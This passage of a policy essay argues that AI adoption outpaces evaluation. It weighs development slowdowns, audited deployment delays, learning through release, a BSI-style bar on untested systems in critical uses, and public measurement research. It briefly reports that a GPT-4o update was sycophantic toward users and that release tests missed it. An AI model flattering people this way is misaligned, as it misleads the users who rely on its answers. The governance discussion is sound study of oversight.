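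In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that organisations are mostly not adopting AI too quickly for tasks where mistakes are dangerous. They say that adoption for such tasks is slow, often taking decades, because AI's safety is so hard to establish. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

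They also think that user totals exaggerate how much people rely on generative AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People probably use it much more today, but the distinction still matters because someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who delegates half their job each count as one user.

Medicine supports the argument, at least where a regulator must give permission. In October 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration said it had authorised no medical device that used generative AI. A few weeks later, OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT. The DFKI brochure likewise says that language models meet the requirements for trustworthiness only to a small extent, which severely limits their use in fields such as medicine and law.

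But people in these fields don't always wait for permission. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors in early 2024 and found that 20% had used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those, 28%, or nearly 6% of all the doctors surveyed, had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Most of the doctors who used AI had probably used ordinary chatbots that no medical regulator had approved. Patients consult the same chatbots about their symptoms. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in a medical setting, with more than 300,000 real interactions, that found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

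AI companies are another exception. Amodei writes that models now produce most of the code at the major companies, where a fault could affect the next generation of models. No outside authority had to approve this use of models.

Adoption therefore seems to depend on who decides as well as on what is at stake. It is slow when an institution has to answer for mistakes, as a hospital does when it buys a diagnostic device, and fast when a doctor, patient or programmer can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about adoption by institutions, but user totals are weak evidence of how much serious work people do with chatbots without needing approval.

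Their argument also implies that poor testing hurts people who want more AI. A hospital that can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one may reject both. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that reliable evaluation would speed up adoption by giving people a reason to trust systems that deserve it.

### Slowing down

One way to narrow the gap is to develop or release models more slowly. In 2023, this demand came mainly from people outside the companies or from researchers with little power over them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory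 safety rules in September.

Why don't the companies simply slow down? Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains it with a standard problem from game theory. Suppose two companies can each release a model now or test it for another month. The numbers show how well each outcome suits company A and company B:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
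| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by releasing, whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or releases (2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

Real companies have more reasons for caution than this table includes. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety. An unsafe model can damage the company that builds it, but a company will probably slow down less for risks that fall on others. A long pause would need an agreement or a law.

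An agreement also needs someone to check that the companies keep it. In 2023, the BSI rejected the proposed six-month pause because it saw no effective way to do this. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September for this purpose. They partly answer the BSI's objection, since someone inside a company can see whether it is training a larger model, but they would cover only the companies that admit them. Krywko also reports that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit. In June, Amodei had gone further, proposing to let the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

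*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more limited proposal. A company would register each version of a substantially more capable model with an auditor by filing a short digital fingerprint. For a fixed period, initially ten days and perhaps later as many as 90, the company could use that version only for safety tests, though it could continue training. An auditor could check this rule more easily than a promise to "go slower", because the fingerprint shows which version the company registered and when.

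Such delays give testers time to use existing methods but are far too short for the missing research. The experiment by Bean and colleagues took more than a year from its first participants to publication. A slowdown would narrow the gap only if someone also funded research during that time.

### Learning through release

OpenAI has long defended the opposite approach of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. Its strongest argument is that some problems appear only in use. None of OpenAI's release tests measured the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, but users noticed it within days.

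Medicine also learns this way. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of suspected side effects helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. The authorities then warned the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17, and adjusted their doses. In another case, reports that some medical devices failed more often for people of certain races led to new guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in their trials.

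But the vaccines had already been through large trials, and doctors and manufacturers had to report certain problems. Generative AI has much less testing and required reporting of this kind, so its developers learn mainly about faults that users notice and complain about. Researchers learn more from a release when they plan the study beforehand. For instance, the town can compare visitors with and without the chatbot only while some still don't have it.

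Learning about a system by releasing it is also unfair if the people who bear the risk have no say in it. Unlike a volunteer who tries an experimental chatbot, a resident who misses a deadline after following its advice hasn't accepted that it may be wrong. Releasing the system first for low-risk tasks reduces this problem, but what researchers learn from its answers about recipes may not apply to its answers about eviction notices.

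### Barring untested systems from critical uses

As an alternative to a pause, the BSI proposed a middle course of keeping powerful systems out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. The BSI's *Fragenkatalog zur Öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales am 24.05.2023* (2023), which contains its written answers to the Bundestag committee, gives the areas in the draft AI Act as examples.

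This is easier to enforce than a pause, because a regulator can more easily find out whether a hospital or power company is using a system than find a training run in a foreign data centre. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use AI where failure is most harmful, and leaves everyone else free to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar already happens in regulated fields.

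The rule can't cover a doctor or patient who consults a general chatbot privately, and it only works if effective tests exist. Without such tests, a regulator has to either ban useful systems indefinitely or accept documents in place of measurements. The EU avoided this choice by postponing its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the BSI's condition is still not fully in force.

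The BSI's position is nevertheless the most defensible of the three for critical uses, because it limits the worst harm without assuming that companies or countries will cooperate. It also creates demand for tests, since a company that wants to sell to hospitals has a reason to help develop them. But no single company will pay for methods that all its competitors can use, so the rule still depends on public research.

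### Public research on measurement

The political scientist Donald Stokes offered a way to describe the research that is needed. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he objected to the idea that research is either basic or applied. He asked separately whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether a practical use guides the choice of problem.

| | No particular use in view | Guided by a use |
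|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Does not** | The research behind Roger Tory Peterson's guide to North American birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

While trying to stop beer and milk from spoiling and people from falling ill, Pasteur helped establish that microbes cause fermentation and disease. Stokes called this "use-inspired basic research", a term that Weidinger and colleagues apply to AI evaluation. Finding out which kinds of question make language models fail together would be closer to this kind of research, because it would help every tester decide how many questions to ask. Writing another thousand questions for the town's chatbot would be more like Edison's applied work.

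Several public programmes do some of this work:

- **United States.** NIST has run a pilot called ARIA, which combines model tests and red teaming with trials by ordinary users. Its "Zero Draft" project tries to speed up standards by giving committees an early text to work from.
- **United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a free platform for running evaluations, besides testing leading models itself.
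- **Germany.** Within MISSION KI, DFKI's TrustifAI project develops test criteria and methods, and tries them on five medical applications, including the detection of skin cancer and forecasts of demand for ambulances. At the research centre CERTAIN, DFKI's researchers examine whether language models can learn complex rules or only recall facts.

Most of TrustifAI's five cases are more like the scratch detector than a chatbot. They are a sensible place to start, but success with them won't show how to test open-ended conversations. ARIA comes closer to the missing research because it includes real users. A shared platform such as Inspect saves testers work but doesn't establish whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

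Public money also has to last longer than a typical project grant. The German advisory group wants certification that continues as systems change, and research on mathematical proofs for some safety-critical components, though it acknowledges that such proofs are hard to scale up and automate. Weidinger and colleagues point out that researchers could once run a standard language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours, whereas HELM was expensive even though Anthropic and Microsoft let its creators use their models for free. An institute that depends on such favours may find it harder to publish unwelcome results. An institute with a permanent budget could also follow the same kinds of systems for years, as Wiley's agency did with food, and repeat its experiments on each new generation of models.
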